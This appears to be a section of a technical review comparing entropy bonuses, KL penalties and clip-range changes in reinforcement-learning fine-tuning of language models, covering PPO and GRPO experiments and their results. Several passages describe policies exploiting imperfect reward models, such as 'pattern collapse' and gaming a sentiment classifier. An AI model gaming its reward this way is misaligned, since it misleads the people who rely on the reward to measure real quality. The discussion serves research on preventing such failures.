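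Developers can avoid most of the extra memory. The release notes for version 0.4.1 of verl describe two options that, with specialised code, "drastically" reduce it:

- Chunking calculates the entropy for a few positions at a time. A chunk of 1,024 positions needs about 0.6 GB per copy instead of 4.9 GB.
- Checkpointing throws the intermediate results away and calculates them again when the gradient needs them, which saves memory but takes a little longer.

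Memory use could be lower still, because computing the gradient, $-p_i(\ln p_i + H)$, requires only the logits and two numbers per position: the entropy and the sum that normalises the probabilities. Custom code could add the result directly to the clipped term's gradient. Saving memory is therefore a plausible reason for an early implementation to have omitted the bonus, but it is a poor reason to omit it now.

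A KL penalty in the reward needs less memory for its entropy term. Rewards need no gradient, so the log-probability of the sampled token is enough, and its negative equals the entropy on average. A developer could add this negative log-probability to the reward without a reference model and get an entropy bonus with almost no extra memory. This bonus would differ from PPO's because each token would also get credit for the entropy of later tokens. Like $k_1$, the negative log-probability does not work if it is used in the loss instead.

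The KL penalty takes more memory than the bonus because it needs a reference model. At 16 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter reference model takes 14 GB, nearly three times the 4.9 GB in the example above. Setting the KL coefficient to zero in OpenRLHF removes the reference model, and verl loads it only if the user turns on a KL penalty. Developers can reduce this memory use too, by keeping the reference model in ordinary computer memory while it is idle, as verl recommends for models above 7 billion parameters. So memory use isn't a reason to prefer the penalty over the bonus, although adding the bonus to a run that already has the penalty does take more memory.

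### Logging entropy without rewarding it

Many developers log entropy even when they don't use an entropy bonus. Logging takes less memory than a bonus because it needs no gradient, so the software can discard the intermediate results immediately. In OpenRLHF, setting the entropy coefficient to 0 logs entropy without adding it to the loss, while setting it to "None" turns the calculation off. verl's *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a Chinese-language guide to training settings, lists a separate switch, off by default, for calculating the policy's entropy.

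TRL logs two entropy metrics that give different values for the same policy. `objective/entropy` sums the negative log-probabilities of the sampled tokens over a whole response, before the policy update. `policy/entropy_avg` uses the full distribution and averages over positions during the update. For a policy with 0.5 nats per token and TRL's default response length of 53 tokens, the first would be about 26.5 and the second about 0.5. The two are easy to confuse because the documentation calls `objective/entropy` a "mean token-level" measure. A response-level sum also falls when responses get shorter, even if the policy is no more certain about any token.

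### The experiment by Zheng and colleagues

Zheng and colleagues compared the entropy bonus with the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF, with PPO and a learned reward model. They used OpenChineseLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model further trained on Chinese text, and fine-tuned it on a million examples of instructions and dialogue. They trained the reward model on 30,000 of the comparisons that professional annotators made between pairs of Chinese responses. For reinforcement learning, they used 20,000 prompts that asked for help and 8,000 that tested whether the model would avoid harmful answers. The policy generated 128 responses at a time, and each gradient step used 32 of them.

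They wanted to prevent a failure they call pattern collapse. With basic PPO, the reward rose and the training loss looked stable, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the responses better. The policy had found patterns that the reward model scored too highly. Its responses grew longer, it moved far from the reference model, and its perplexity fell. Perplexity here measures how uncertain the model is about its own text. It is roughly the exponential of entropy per token, so 0.5 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 1.65. Entropy therefore fell during the collapse, but the main harm came from exploiting an imperfect reward model.

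Several changes to PPO delayed the collapse, but only two gave lasting stability:

- Normalising the rewards and clipping them to a narrow range kept training stable for a while. The policy's divergence from the reference model kept rising, which they took as a sign that it would collapse later.
- Changing PPO's clip range made little difference. This is unlike the robotics experiments, where clipping between successive policies seemed to be enough.
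- Computing the probability ratio against the reference model instead of the previous policy caused fluctuations late in training. Combining this with a KL penalty made training steadier but worsened the final policy.
- A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 kept training stable for longer. The responses improved markedly while the divergence from the reference model stayed close to zero.
- An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 also gave lasting stability, provided that they clipped it at the right threshold.

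The results for the bonus depended heavily on that threshold. An appendix compares runs with and without clipping, with the bonus added to a standard PPO setup. Changing the threshold by only 10% was enough to make training fail. The same setup trained normally without the bonus, so the bonus must have caused the failure.

They explain that, without clipping, the policy tends to make the bonus as large as it can. The bonus keeps growing until the policy picks tokens uniformly at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a coefficient of 0.01, the bonus would then be 0.115 per token, compared with 0.005 for a policy with 0.5 nats of entropy. A KL penalty doesn't create the same incentive, because the best the policy can do is reduce the penalty to zero by matching the reference model.

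Clipping presumably stops the bonus from growing once it reaches the threshold, so more entropy then earns no extra bonus. If so, a tipping point in training could explain the sharp boundary between success and failure. The reward could still control the policy if the threshold were just below the tipping point, but a slightly higher threshold would let the bonus push the policy past it. The feedback loop between mistakes at different positions could produce such a tipping point, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

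Zheng and colleagues concluded that even a well-tuned bonus had no obvious advantage over the KL penalty, and recommended the penalty. Their results justify that advice for someone who has to choose between the two. When they varied the KL coefficient, larger values consistently gave less reward and less divergence. A developer can tune that coefficient by trial and error, whereas a threshold that fails after a 10% change would probably need retuning for each new model and dataset.

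The SkyRL contribution by pbokc contains an example of the coding differences that Zheng and colleagues blame for the conflicting earlier results. One revision multiplied the entropy by the on/off setting instead of the coefficient, so anyone who switched the bonus on would have trained with a coefficient of 1, whatever value they had chosen. An automated reviewer found the error before the maintainers accepted the code. The accompanying test checked only that entropy rose quickly at a coefficient of 10, so it didn't measure whether the bonus was useful.

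Other components of PPO training are also sensitive to implementation details, so that sensitivity alone isn't a reason to drop the entropy bonus. When Hugging Face's engineers replaced TensorFlow's version of the Adam optimiser with PyTorch's and kept the same settings, the estimated divergence between successive policies was six times larger after two rounds of updates. The change hurt larger models more.

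### How much the comparison can settle

Zheng and colleagues tested the entropy bonus less thoroughly than the KL penalty. They tried several KL coefficients but kept the entropy coefficient at 0.01 and varied only the clipping. A smaller coefficient might have needed no clipping threshold. With verifiable rewards, Huang and colleagues found that 0.001 did little damage on maths at lengths where larger values did harm. The two experiments differ too much to show that 0.001 would have worked in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, but together they suggest that 0.01 was an unfavourable choice for the only value tested.

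Zheng and colleagues also judged these runs indirectly, mainly by curves of reward, perplexity, response length and divergence from the reference model. They trained on a random subset of their Chinese data and stopped once they thought they had seen enough to compare the methods. They don't report how many random seeds they used, so it isn't clear how much the curves would vary between repeated runs. This matters most for the 10% result, because a run near a tipping point might succeed or fail by chance.

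The PPO-max paper reports human evaluations of basic PPO and the final PPO-max recipe, but not of the runs with an entropy bonus. Annotators preferred the English PPO-max model's responses to those of the model before reinforcement learning in 62% of harmlessness comparisons, and preferred the earlier model's in 5%. For helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%. PPO-max also ran for 10,000 steps without collapsing. In TRL's benchmark, a 1-billion-parameter model trained to summarise Reddit posts won 64.7% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o mini, up from 33.0% before PPO. Both results show that RLHF can work well without an entropy bonus, but they don't rule out that a bonus would have helped, because neither includes a matching run with one.

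The experiment also didn't measure how many different good responses the policy can still give to one prompt, which is what supporters of the bonus would most want to know. Perplexity doesn't measure this, because a policy may vary the wording of each sentence and still always make the same points. The curves can show that both terms prevented a visible collapse, but a difference in variety between the two could easily have gone unnoticed. The main comparison treats the terms as alternatives, so it doesn't show whether a small bonus would help a policy that already has a KL penalty.

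The case for leaving out the entropy bonus depends on the strength of the KL penalty. Zheng and colleagues report that Anthropic used a coefficient of only 0.001 for its 2022 assistant and found that the penalty had no significant effect on training. In their own runs, a coefficient of 0.05 was critical for stability. The fiftyfold difference in the coefficient is the most obvious explanation for these different results, but it may not be the only one, because the reward models and data also differed. A penalty that barely affects training can't do much to preserve entropy either. Current defaults differ by the same factor, with 0.05 in TRL and 0.001 in verl once the user switches the penalty on, so the experiment supports leaving out the bonus at TRL's setting much better than at verl's.

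## Tests with rewards checked by a program

When the KL penalty is weak or absent, an entropy bonus has to keep entropy up on its own. Most tests of a fixed bonus under these conditions use rewards that a program computes. The bonus usually clearly affected entropy, but few researchers found a coefficient that kept it steady. Results ranged from a clear gain in accuracy to a ruined model.

### A small model learning to add

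The clearest case for the bonus comes from a model with no prior training. Padula and Soemers (2024), in *Exploring RL-based LLM Training for Formal Language Tasks with Programmed Rewards*, trained a small GPT-2-style model to add five random digits step by step. Its vocabulary had only 48 symbols: the numbers from 0 to 45, a plus sign and an equals sign. They first tried supervised training on worked examples, but the model learned only the format of the sums, so they started PPO from random weights, with no KL penalty.

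An expression with an error of $d$ earned

$$R = \frac{2}{1 + e^{d/10}}$$

and an invalid expression earned nothing. A correct answer therefore earned 1, an answer that was off by 5 earned 0.76, and one that was off by 10 earned 0.54.

Without an entropy bonus, entropy collapsed quickly and the model answered 23 to every problem. Five random digits add up to 22.5 on average, so 23 is the best guess for a model that ignores the question, and it earns an average reward of about 0.76. A policy that always answers 23 is hard to improve. For 9 + 8 + 7 + 9 + 6, the answer 23 earns 0.34 and the correct answer, 39, earns 1. PPO can learn that other answers earn more only if the policy sometimes tries a number closer to 39.

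With a coefficient of 0.3, the collapse came later and the model did better than the policy that always answers 23. It still didn't learn to add perfectly, and raising the coefficient seemed to make training less stable. Even so, the improvement is direct evidence that an entropy bonus can get PPO past a poor solution in a language model.

The task is more like an Atari game than like fine-tuning, though. The policy is randomly initialised, so it spreads its probability almost evenly. Nearly every symbol in the vocabulary is a number that could be close to the answer, so random choices often earn a useful reward. In Shen's theory, the bonus speeds up convergence mainly for policies that start out nearly uniform, as this one did.

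The entropy bonus didn't help on a harder task. Padula and Soemers had Pythia 410M, a small pretrained model, fill in missing parts of board games written in a specialised programming language. A program checked whether each game compiled and could be played, then ran 100 random playthroughs to measure whether it was balanced, finished in time and produced a winner. They tried 11 PPO runs with different coefficients for the ordinary bonus and a modified one. None improved the model, and runs with larger coefficients appeared to go wrong sooner. Restoring the KL penalty made no difference. They infer that a lack of exploration wasn't the only problem, and suggest that the task may need a much larger model.

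### A sweep from 0.0001 to 0.01

He, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the widest sweep on a capable model in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*. They used a modified GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards and no KL penalty. The starting model had 7 billion parameters and had already been through one stage of reinforcement learning on maths. The policy generated 16 responses per problem within a 16,000-token context, and they took two gradient steps on each batch of responses.

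They tried five constant coefficients:

- At 0.0001, entropy kept falling towards zero.
- At 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, entropy eventually rose sharply and the model collapsed. The larger the coefficient, the faster entropy rose.

None of the five values kept entropy steady. A value between 0.0001, which was too weak, and 0.0005, which was too strong, might have done so, but that range spans only a factor of five. PPO's value for Atari, 0.01, was at least 20 times larger than any that could have worked here.

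The explosions also took time to develop, so a short trial may not reveal that a coefficient is too large. In an earlier experiment, He and colleagues compared 0.001 with 0.005. The larger value was better at preventing entropy collapse and gave higher test scores, which persuaded them that controlling entropy was worthwhile. In the later sweep, 0.005 ruined the model. The two experiments may have differed in more than length, so the earlier run might not have exploded even if it had continued.

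Entropy exploded in the sweep even though the Skywork recipe removes GRPO groups in which every response fails. Only the bonus acts on the policy in such groups, and the recipe removes them partly because they give the entropy term more relative weight. An increase in failed groups therefore can't explain the explosions. The bonus must be able to outweigh the reward even on problems where some responses succeed and others fail.

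He et al. got good results without an entropy bonus when they trained a distilled 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with one gradient step per batch and no KL penalty. Entropy fell gradually, and the model scored 69.2% on AIME 2024 after 2,700 steps. Their released 7B model, trained with a self-adjusting bonus, scored 70.2%. Entropy fell much faster when they took several gradient steps per batch, so the need for a bonus depends partly on the number of gradient steps per batch.

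### The same coefficient on different data

He and colleagues also ran two experiments with a coefficient of 0.001 that differed only in which set of maths problems they used for training. Entropy declined steadily on one set and rose steadily on the other.

*Magistral* describes a similar contrast for a model with 3 billion parameters, trained using GRPO without a KL penalty. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the training data contained only maths problems, but the same coefficient made entropy explode on a mixture of maths and code. The paper doesn't state the coefficient or compare the accuracy of these runs, but it lists the bonus among the methods that didn't improve performance. Raising $\epsilon_{\text{high}}$, the upper limit of the clip range, worked better on both datasets, as it maintained entropy on maths and let it fall on the mixture.

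One likely reason for this sensitivity is that the balance between bonus and reward depends on how much the choice of token affects the reward. That varies with the problems and the model's ability to solve them, so a coefficient that is too weak on one dataset can be too strong on another. Neither team tested this explanation.

The balance can also shift during a single run. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book subtitled *What Broke & Why*, follows five versions of an agent that answers questions with a search tool. The agent was based on Qwen3-4B, and a program computed its rewards. The first four versions all failed to keep entropy in a useful range:

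- In version 1, entropy collapsed.
- Versions 2 and 3 added a constant entropy bonus. With a low coefficient the collapse returned, and with a high one the output turned into noise.
- Version 4 raised the upper clip limit instead. Entropy fell more slowly and looked stable for a few hundred steps, but eventually collapsed too.

Verma blames the explosion in versions 2 and 3 on the constant coefficient, because the pressure towards collapse changes during training and a bonus that suits one stage may be too weak or too strong at another. This is plausible and would also explain why the Skywork runs exploded only after a delay. But one agent is too little evidence for Verma's conclusion that no constant value can work. It is also slightly unclear whether these versions added the bonus to the reward or, as PPO does, to the loss. Verma describes trying to "bolt a bonus onto the reward", but the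 published settings for version 5 turn off an entropy coefficient in the policy's loss.

### Accuracy with a fixed bonus

An unstable bonus might still be worth using if the model became more accurate before anything went wrong. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gain of this kind. The paper proposes its own method and uses GRPO with a fixed entropy bonus as one of the baselines. The entropy and KL coefficients were both 0.001, which makes this one of the few tests that used both terms.

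The experiments used about 17,000 maths problems to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had learned from a larger one to write long chains of reasoning. The results below are averages over six maths benchmarks and three sample sizes.

| Model | Accuracy of a single answer | Pass@k (k = 8, 16 and 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.8% | 57.6% |
| GRPO | 34.9% | 61.6% |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 40.8% | 65.3% |

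The bonus added 5.9 points to single-answer accuracy and 3.7 points to pass@k. Entropy stayed high throughout training and finally exploded. Cao and colleagues call the bonus's average accuracy "unsatisfactory", which is fair compared with the 44.0% their own method reached, but the bonus still improved substantially on plain GRPO.

However, plain GRPO was a weak baseline here, because it made single answers less accurate than before training. The limit on response length may explain why. Cao and colleagues allowed only 2,048 tokens during training, and models of this kind average more than 10,000 tokens on AIME 2024 problems. A response that hits the limit has no final answer and gets no reward, so the policy can raise its reward by writing less. This also happened in training runs by He and colleagues with a looser limit of 8,000 tokens, where about 40% of responses were cut off at first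 and most of the early gain in reward came from shortening them.

The lengths of the test responses fit this explanation. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, responses averaged 1,007 tokens for the GRPO model and 2,944 for the model with the bonus. Accuracy rose from 29.4% to 40.1%, the largest gain on any of the six benchmarks. The bonus may therefore have helped mainly by stopping the policy from cutting its reasoning short, and a longer limit might have done the same.

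The second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, writes shorter responses, averaging less than 1,000 tokens in the tests. The bonus barely changed their average length. Single-answer accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, from 38.7% to 39.6%, and pass@16 rose by about two points. These results are consistent with the bonus helping mainly by preventing harmful shortening, though the two models also differ in other ways.

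Effects were smaller in other tests. Shen reports that Cui and colleagues changed the strength of the bonus and saw no change in validation accuracy on some maths tasks. In Shen's own GRPO runs, a fixed coefficient of 0.002 also brought little gain.

The table collects the main results. Where a cell says "not reported", the paper gives no accuracy for that comparison.

| Test | Algorithm and KL penalty | Model and task | Entropy coefficient | Effect on entropy | Effect on accuracy |
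|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padula and Soemers | PPO, none | Untrained GPT-2-style model, addition | 0.3 | Delayed collapse | Beat the policy that always answered 23 |
| He and colleagues, early test | GRPO, not stated | Reasoning model, maths and code benchmarks | 0.001 and 0.005 | Less collapse at 0.005 | Higher at 0.005 |
| He and colleagues, sweep | GRPO, none | 7B reasoning model, maths | 0.0001 | Fell towards zero | No lasting benefit described |
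| He and colleagues, sweep | GRPO, none | 7B reasoning model, maths | 0.0005 to 0.01 | Exploded | Model collapsed |
| He and colleagues, two datasets | GRPO, not stated | Maths | 0.001 | Fell on one, rose on the other | Not reported |
| *Magistral* | GRPO, none | 3B model, maths | Not stated | Fell | Not reported |
| *Magistral* | GRPO, none | 3B model, maths and code | Same as for maths | Exploded | Not reported |
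| Cao and colleagues | GRPO, 0.001 | 1.5B reasoning model, maths | 0.001 | Exploded | +5.9 points |
| Cao and colleagues | GRPO, 0.001 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | 0.001 | Not reported | +0.9 points |
| Verma | GRPO variant | Qwen3-4B, search agent | Lower and higher constants | Collapsed or exploded | Incoherent output at high values |

The results in this table for an entropy coefficient of 0.001 include falling entropy, rising entropy, a collapsed model and a gain of nearly six points, so copying a value from another paper is a poor way to choose the coefficient.

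### How much applies to RLHF with PPO

The right coefficient probably depends on the data in RLHF too, since Zheng and colleagues found a similar sensitivity with PPO and a reward model. The specific values probably won't transfer, because the same coefficient has a different strength in different algorithms. GRPO usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If rewards are 0 or 1, this doubles the advantages when half the responses are correct and multiplies them by 3.3 when only a tenth are. The entropy term doesn't change, so it becomes relatively weaker. In RLHF, the relative strength of the bonus depends on how the software scales the reward model's scores and the advantages.

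The KL penalty makes a bigger difference. Most of these tests had none, while RLHF usually has one. With both a KL penalty (coefficient $\beta$) and an entropy bonus (coefficient $c_2$), the optimal policy raises each token's reference probability to the power $\beta/(\beta+c_2)$. The table shows how this changes the probability of a one-in-a-million token at the coefficients used in these tests and in TRL, before applying the reward and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1.

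| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Entropy coefficient $c_2$ | Power | Weight of the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 1, the same as every other token |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.98 | 1.3 in a million |

With TRL's default KL coefficient of 0.05, a bonus of 0.001 would hardly change the weight of unlikely tokens, so an explosion like those in the Skywork sweep seems much less likely. But the bonus would do little good, because it would strengthen the KL penalty's entropy term by only 2%.

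The penalty gives much less protection when both coefficients are 0.001, as in the experiments by Cao and colleagues. The formula is only a rough guide to their runs, because GRPO's usual KL estimator pulls towards the reference model in a different way. Still, their result shows that a weak KL penalty isn't enough to prevent an explosion.

These tests probably understate how well an entropy bonus works in RLHF, because they allow much longer responses. The Skywork model could write up to 16,000 tokens, whereas TRL's default limit for RLHF is 53. Small errors compound less in short responses, and a small bonus did help at short limits in the PPO experiments by Huang, Lu and colleagues. Modern chat models often write more than 53 tokens, so this advantage shrinks as RLHF moves towards longer responses.

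Higher entropy would also make the policy produce more unfamiliar text, which a learned reward model may score too highly but a reliable checker would not.

Padula and Soemers ran one experiment closer to RLHF. They used PPO to make GPT-2 write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward model. They compared three entropy coefficients, apparently with the KL penalty on, since they tested its removal separately. Higher coefficients raised entropy as intended, but the resulting policies earned less reward. They acknowledge that a more thorough search might find a better setting.

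This result is only weak evidence against the bonus. The easiest way to get a high score from a sentiment classifier is to repeat a few enthusiastic phrases, so a policy that varies its reviews will tend to score lower even if readers prefer the variety. Removing the KL penalty raised the same model's reward, but Padula and Soemers caution that the writing may have gotten worse. Reward is therefore a poor measure of the value of either the bonus or the penalty on this task. Like Zheng and colleagues, Padula and Soemers didn't measure how many different good responses the model could give to the same prompt.

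### Too few repeated runs

Most of these comparisons appear to rest on a single training run per setting. Padula and Soemers show six runs of PPO without a bonus on the addition task, so the collapse to 23 wasn't a fluke. The evidence that the bonus helped on that task is weaker, because they say they compared coefficients without thoroughly searching the settings.

The evidence for entropy explosions is strong even without repeated runs. Several teams saw them independently, with different models and software. In the Skywork sweep, entropy also rose faster at each larger coefficient. If the coefficient had no effect on the speed, the chance of four runs falling in that order would be 1 in 24.

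The effect of the data is less certain. In a run close to the boundary between falling and exploding entropy, the random seed could determine which happens, so one run on each dataset can't fully separate the effect of the data from luck. The similar contrast in *Magistral* makes luck a less likely explanation, but a few repeated runs on each dataset would have settled the question.

Small differences in accuracy are the least reliable. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 16 attempts at each give 480 answers. At 25% accuracy, random sampling of those answers gives a standard error of up to 2 points, before counting any variation between training runs. Cao and colleagues report that adding the bonus raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 by 1.0 point, a gain that sampling alone could easily produce. When measured by pass@16, the same model with the bonus solved one more problem on AIME 2024,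 two more on AIME 2025 and two more on AMC 2023, but four fewer on MATH500.

The 1.5B model's gain of nearly 11 points on OlympiadBench is far too large for sampling noise to explain. It could still vary between training runs, and repeating the run wouldn't show whether the bonus or the short response limit caused it. Finding out would require comparing runs with and without the bonus at a limit long enough for the model to finish its answers.

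## Controlling entropy through clipping and update rules

Some of the entropy loss that a bonus is supposed to counteract comes from PPO's clip range. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, PPO stops pushing up a token that began the round at a probability of 0.01 once it reaches 0.012. A token that began at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so the clip never limits its rise. An unlikely token that rises to the limit every round needs 22 rounds to get from 0.01 to 0.5. If developers can keep entropy up by changing how PPO updates the policy, they may not need an entropy bonus.

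### Raising the upper limit

*DAPO* (2025), which introduced the GRPO variant of that name, proposed a remedy called Clip-Higher. It raises $\epsilon_{\text{high}}$ to 0.28 but leaves $\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ at 0.2, because raising that too would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero. With the higher upper limit, the token with probability 0.01 can rise to 0.0128 in one round and needs 16 rounds instead of 22 to reach 0.5.

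DAPO's ablation trained the Qwen2.5-32B base model on maths problems, with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, and added one change at a time. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30% with plain GRPO to 50% with every change included. The largest gain, eight points, came from dropping groups whose responses all earned the same reward. Clip-Higher raised accuracy only from 36% to 38%, which could be sampling noise on 30 problems. The better evidence for Clip-Higher is that it prevented the entropy collapse that occurred without it.

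Clip-Higher needs tuning too, because an upper clipping limit of 0.28 doesn't transfer reliably between training setups. In the Skywork runs, He and colleagues tried Clip-Higher on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model whose entropy collapsed quickly, using GRPO with four gradient steps per batch and no KL penalty. Limits of 0.25 and 0.265 prevented the collapse and improved test scores. At 0.28, only 6% above 0.265, entropy rose sharply and the scores didn't improve. Verma had the opposite problem with a search agent, whose entropy eventually collapsed despite a higher upper limit.

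### Why the two limits have opposite effects

In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) worked out how each side of the clip range affects entropy. Clipping cancels some updates, so its effect depends on which ones. In a pretrained model, one token usually has nearly all the probability, and a small update can't change that token's probability by the 20% needed to reach a clip limit, so the tokens that do reach the limits are mostly unlikely ones.

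- The upper limit stops PPO from raising unlikely tokens that earned a positive advantage. Raising them would have spread the distribution out, so the upper limit lowers entropy.
- The lower limit stops PPO from pushing down unlikely tokens that earned a negative advantage. Pushing them down would have sharpened the distribution, so the lower limit raises entropy.

Their formula adds two terms to the covariance rule. Let $u = -\ln\pi - H$, which is positive for tokens whose log-probability is below the policy's average. For the natural policy gradient, and leaving out a factor for how often training visits the position,

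$$\Delta H \approx \eta\Big(-\text{Cov}(\ln\pi, A) + \mathbb{E}\big[|A|\,u\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{low}}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[A\,u\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{high}}\big]\Big)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{\text{low}}$ equals 1 when PPO clips a penalised token at the lower limit and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbf{1}_{\text{high}}$ does the same for a rewarded token at the upper limit. If clipping mostly affects unlikely tokens, both expectations are positive, and the two limits have opposite effects on entropy.

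The proof that they are positive holds only when the policy is very confident. For a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, the top token must have a probability of roughly 98.7% or more. Park and colleagues measured a top probability of at least 99% at 63% of positions in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before training, and at 86% after 360 steps. The theorem therefore covers most positions, but it leaves out the uncertain ones, where most of the entropy is. Evidence for the mechanism there has to come from experiments.

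To remove the reward signal, Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on school maths problems and gave each response a reward of 0 or 1 by coin flip. This makes the covariance term zero on average, leaving only the clipping terms. Entropy fell when both clipping limits were 0.2 and rose when the upper limit was removed. Llama and OLMo models also lost entropy under symmetric clipping, and adding a KL penalty of 0.001 didn't change the pattern for Qwen.

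The random drift that Huang, Yan and colleagues describe could explain part of the fall, because it lowers entropy even when rewards carry no information, but it can't easily explain why removing one limit made entropy rise instead. A test on a Qwen model with random initial weights, whose next-token distribution is nearly uniform, supports the idea that pretraining plays a role. The model's entropy changed by less than 0.0001 nats in 30 passes through the data.

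Random rewards have raised the maths scores of some Qwen models, and Park and colleagues suggest that falling entropy caused the gains. This can be only part of the explanation, because the Llama and OLMo models also lost entropy, yet earlier work had found little or no gain in accuracy for those families.

A second experiment used real rewards and AdamW, the optimiser developers use in practice. After one shared update of Qwen2.5-3B, Park and colleagues copied the complete training state and ran the next update four times, with neither clipping limit, with each one alone, and with both. They repeated this for 18 combinations of checkpoint and batch. On average, the lower limit raised entropy by about 0.0006 nats and the upper limit lowered it by about 0.0015. This is the most convincing evidence in the paper, because the copies differed only in which limits applied. The results also indicate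 that the usual symmetric range lowers entropy on balance.

The accuracy results come from training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on competition maths using GRPO with no KL penalty or entropy bonus. The table gives averages over four benchmarks, with the standard deviation across three training runs.

| Clip range | Pass@32 | Average accuracy of a single answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 1.0 |
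| No lower limit | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 35.6 ± 1.8 |
| No upper limit | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 3.1 |

Removing the upper limit raised pass@32 by five points and left single-answer accuracy about the same, which is consistent with the model preserving more variety in its answers. Each setting had only three runs, though most tests of the entropy bonus had fewer. Entropy declined even without the upper limit because the model was now learning from real rewards, which lowers entropy by itself.

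Tightening the lower clipping limit also raises entropy, but tightening it too far can make entropy explode. In a sweep of 15 settings on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, this happened at all three values of $\epsilon_{\text{high}}$ when $\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ was 0.1, but not when it was 0.15. Across the sweep, higher entropy was associated with higher pass@32 but had no clear relationship with single-answer accuracy.

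This mechanism doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, so it should also operate in RLHF. Zheng and colleagues found that changing PPO's clip range made little difference with a learned reward model. If they moved both limits together, the two effects would have partly cancelled. Testing asymmetric limits in RLHF would be more informative.

### Restraining individual tokens

Clip-Higher treats every token alike, though a few tokens account for much of the loss of entropy. Cui and colleagues followed up their covariance analysis with two methods aimed at those tokens. Each sampled token gets a score,

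$$\big(\ln\pi(a_t) - \overline{\ln\pi}\big)\big(A_t - \bar{A}\big)$$

where the bars are averages over the batch. A high score means either that a likely token earned an above-average advantage or that an unlikely one earned a below-average advantage. Both updates sharpen the distribution.

- Clip-Cov picks a small random selection of high-scoring tokens, about two in every 10,000, and removes their contribution to the gradient.
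- KL-Cov takes the highest-scoring tokens and adds a KL penalty to them. This penalty measures the distance from the policy that sampled the response, not from the reference model.

In Cui and colleagues' maths experiments, the better results beat GRPO by an average of 2.0 percentage points with a 7B model and 6.4 points with a 32B model. When Yu and colleagues later trained a 7B model with Clip-Cov, its MATH500 accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and did not recover.

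Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, developed a related score and tested it with PPO itself. They calculate how updating on one sampled token $k$ changes the entropy at its position:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta A\,(S_k - \bar{S}), \qquad S_i = p_i(\ln p_i + H)$$

where $\bar{S}$ is the policy's average of $S_i$ over the vocabulary. For the distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the difference $S_k - \bar{S}$ is +0.14, −0.33 and −0.32. Penalising one of the unlikely tokens therefore lowers entropy more than twice as much as penalising the most likely token raises it. The calculation needs an advantage only for the token the policy sampled, whereas the full covariance rule needs one for every token in the vocabulary.

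Their two methods discard the updates of tokens whose scores are unusually far from the average. One compares $S_k$ with its average over the batch, and the other first subtracts $\bar{S}$ at each position. Both methods apply only to tokens with a negative advantage. Since PPO gives each token its own advantage, the methods can act on some tokens of a response and not others.

The PPO test, reported in an appendix, used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, competition maths problems and a right-or-wrong reward. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty, but the paper doesn't state whether PPO used one. DAPO500 consists of 500 problems held out from the training collection. All figures are percentages.

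| Training | AIME24 | AIME25 | DAPO500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.35 | 6.67 | 31.55 |
| PPO | 16.15 | 13.75 | 40.98 |
| PPO, scores compared over the batch | 16.56 | 15.31 | 46.12 |
| PPO, scores adjusted at each position | 17.60 | 15.21 | 44.50 |
| GRPO | 16.88 | 15.42 | 48.03 |

If the scores average eight answers per problem, as in the GRPO tests, sampling noise could explain the gains of 0.4 to 1.6 points on AIME but not those of 5.1 and 3.5 points on DAPO500. The table appears to compare single training runs, so variation between runs could also have contributed to the gains. Plain GRPO also beat both modified versions of PPO on DAPO500, so some of the improvement may only make up for a weak PPO baseline.

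This is still useful evidence about PPO, because an entropy control that adds no term to the objective raised accuracy. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the control with an entropy bonus, so the result doesn't show that the control is better. They also report only average accuracy for PPO, so the effect on pass@k is unknown.

The cut-off for an unusual score needs to be chosen carefully. In a separate GRPO experiment, Wang and colleagues tested an extreme case by removing every update that rewarded a token with a positive $S_k$. Entropy rose uncontrollably, as it does when the entropy bonus is too large.

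### A comparison with the plain bonus

*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these methods with an ordinary entropy bonus in the same setup, training two 7B models on maths problems with verifiable rewards. The table shows the results averaged over six maths benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
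|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.4 | 46.7 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 50.4 | 46.5 |
| Clip-Higher | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 53.0 | 46.0 |
| Changing clip limits (increase, then decrease) | 56.1 | 47.4 |

Clip-Higher beat the bonus on both models, in line with *Magistral*'s comparison, and the bonus did no better than plain GRPO. But Chen and colleagues included the bonus as a baseline for their own method, and a fixed bonus is so sensitive to its coefficient that a poor result may reflect only the value they chose. Most of the differences in the Qwen2.5-7B column are a point or less and could easily disappear in a repeated run.

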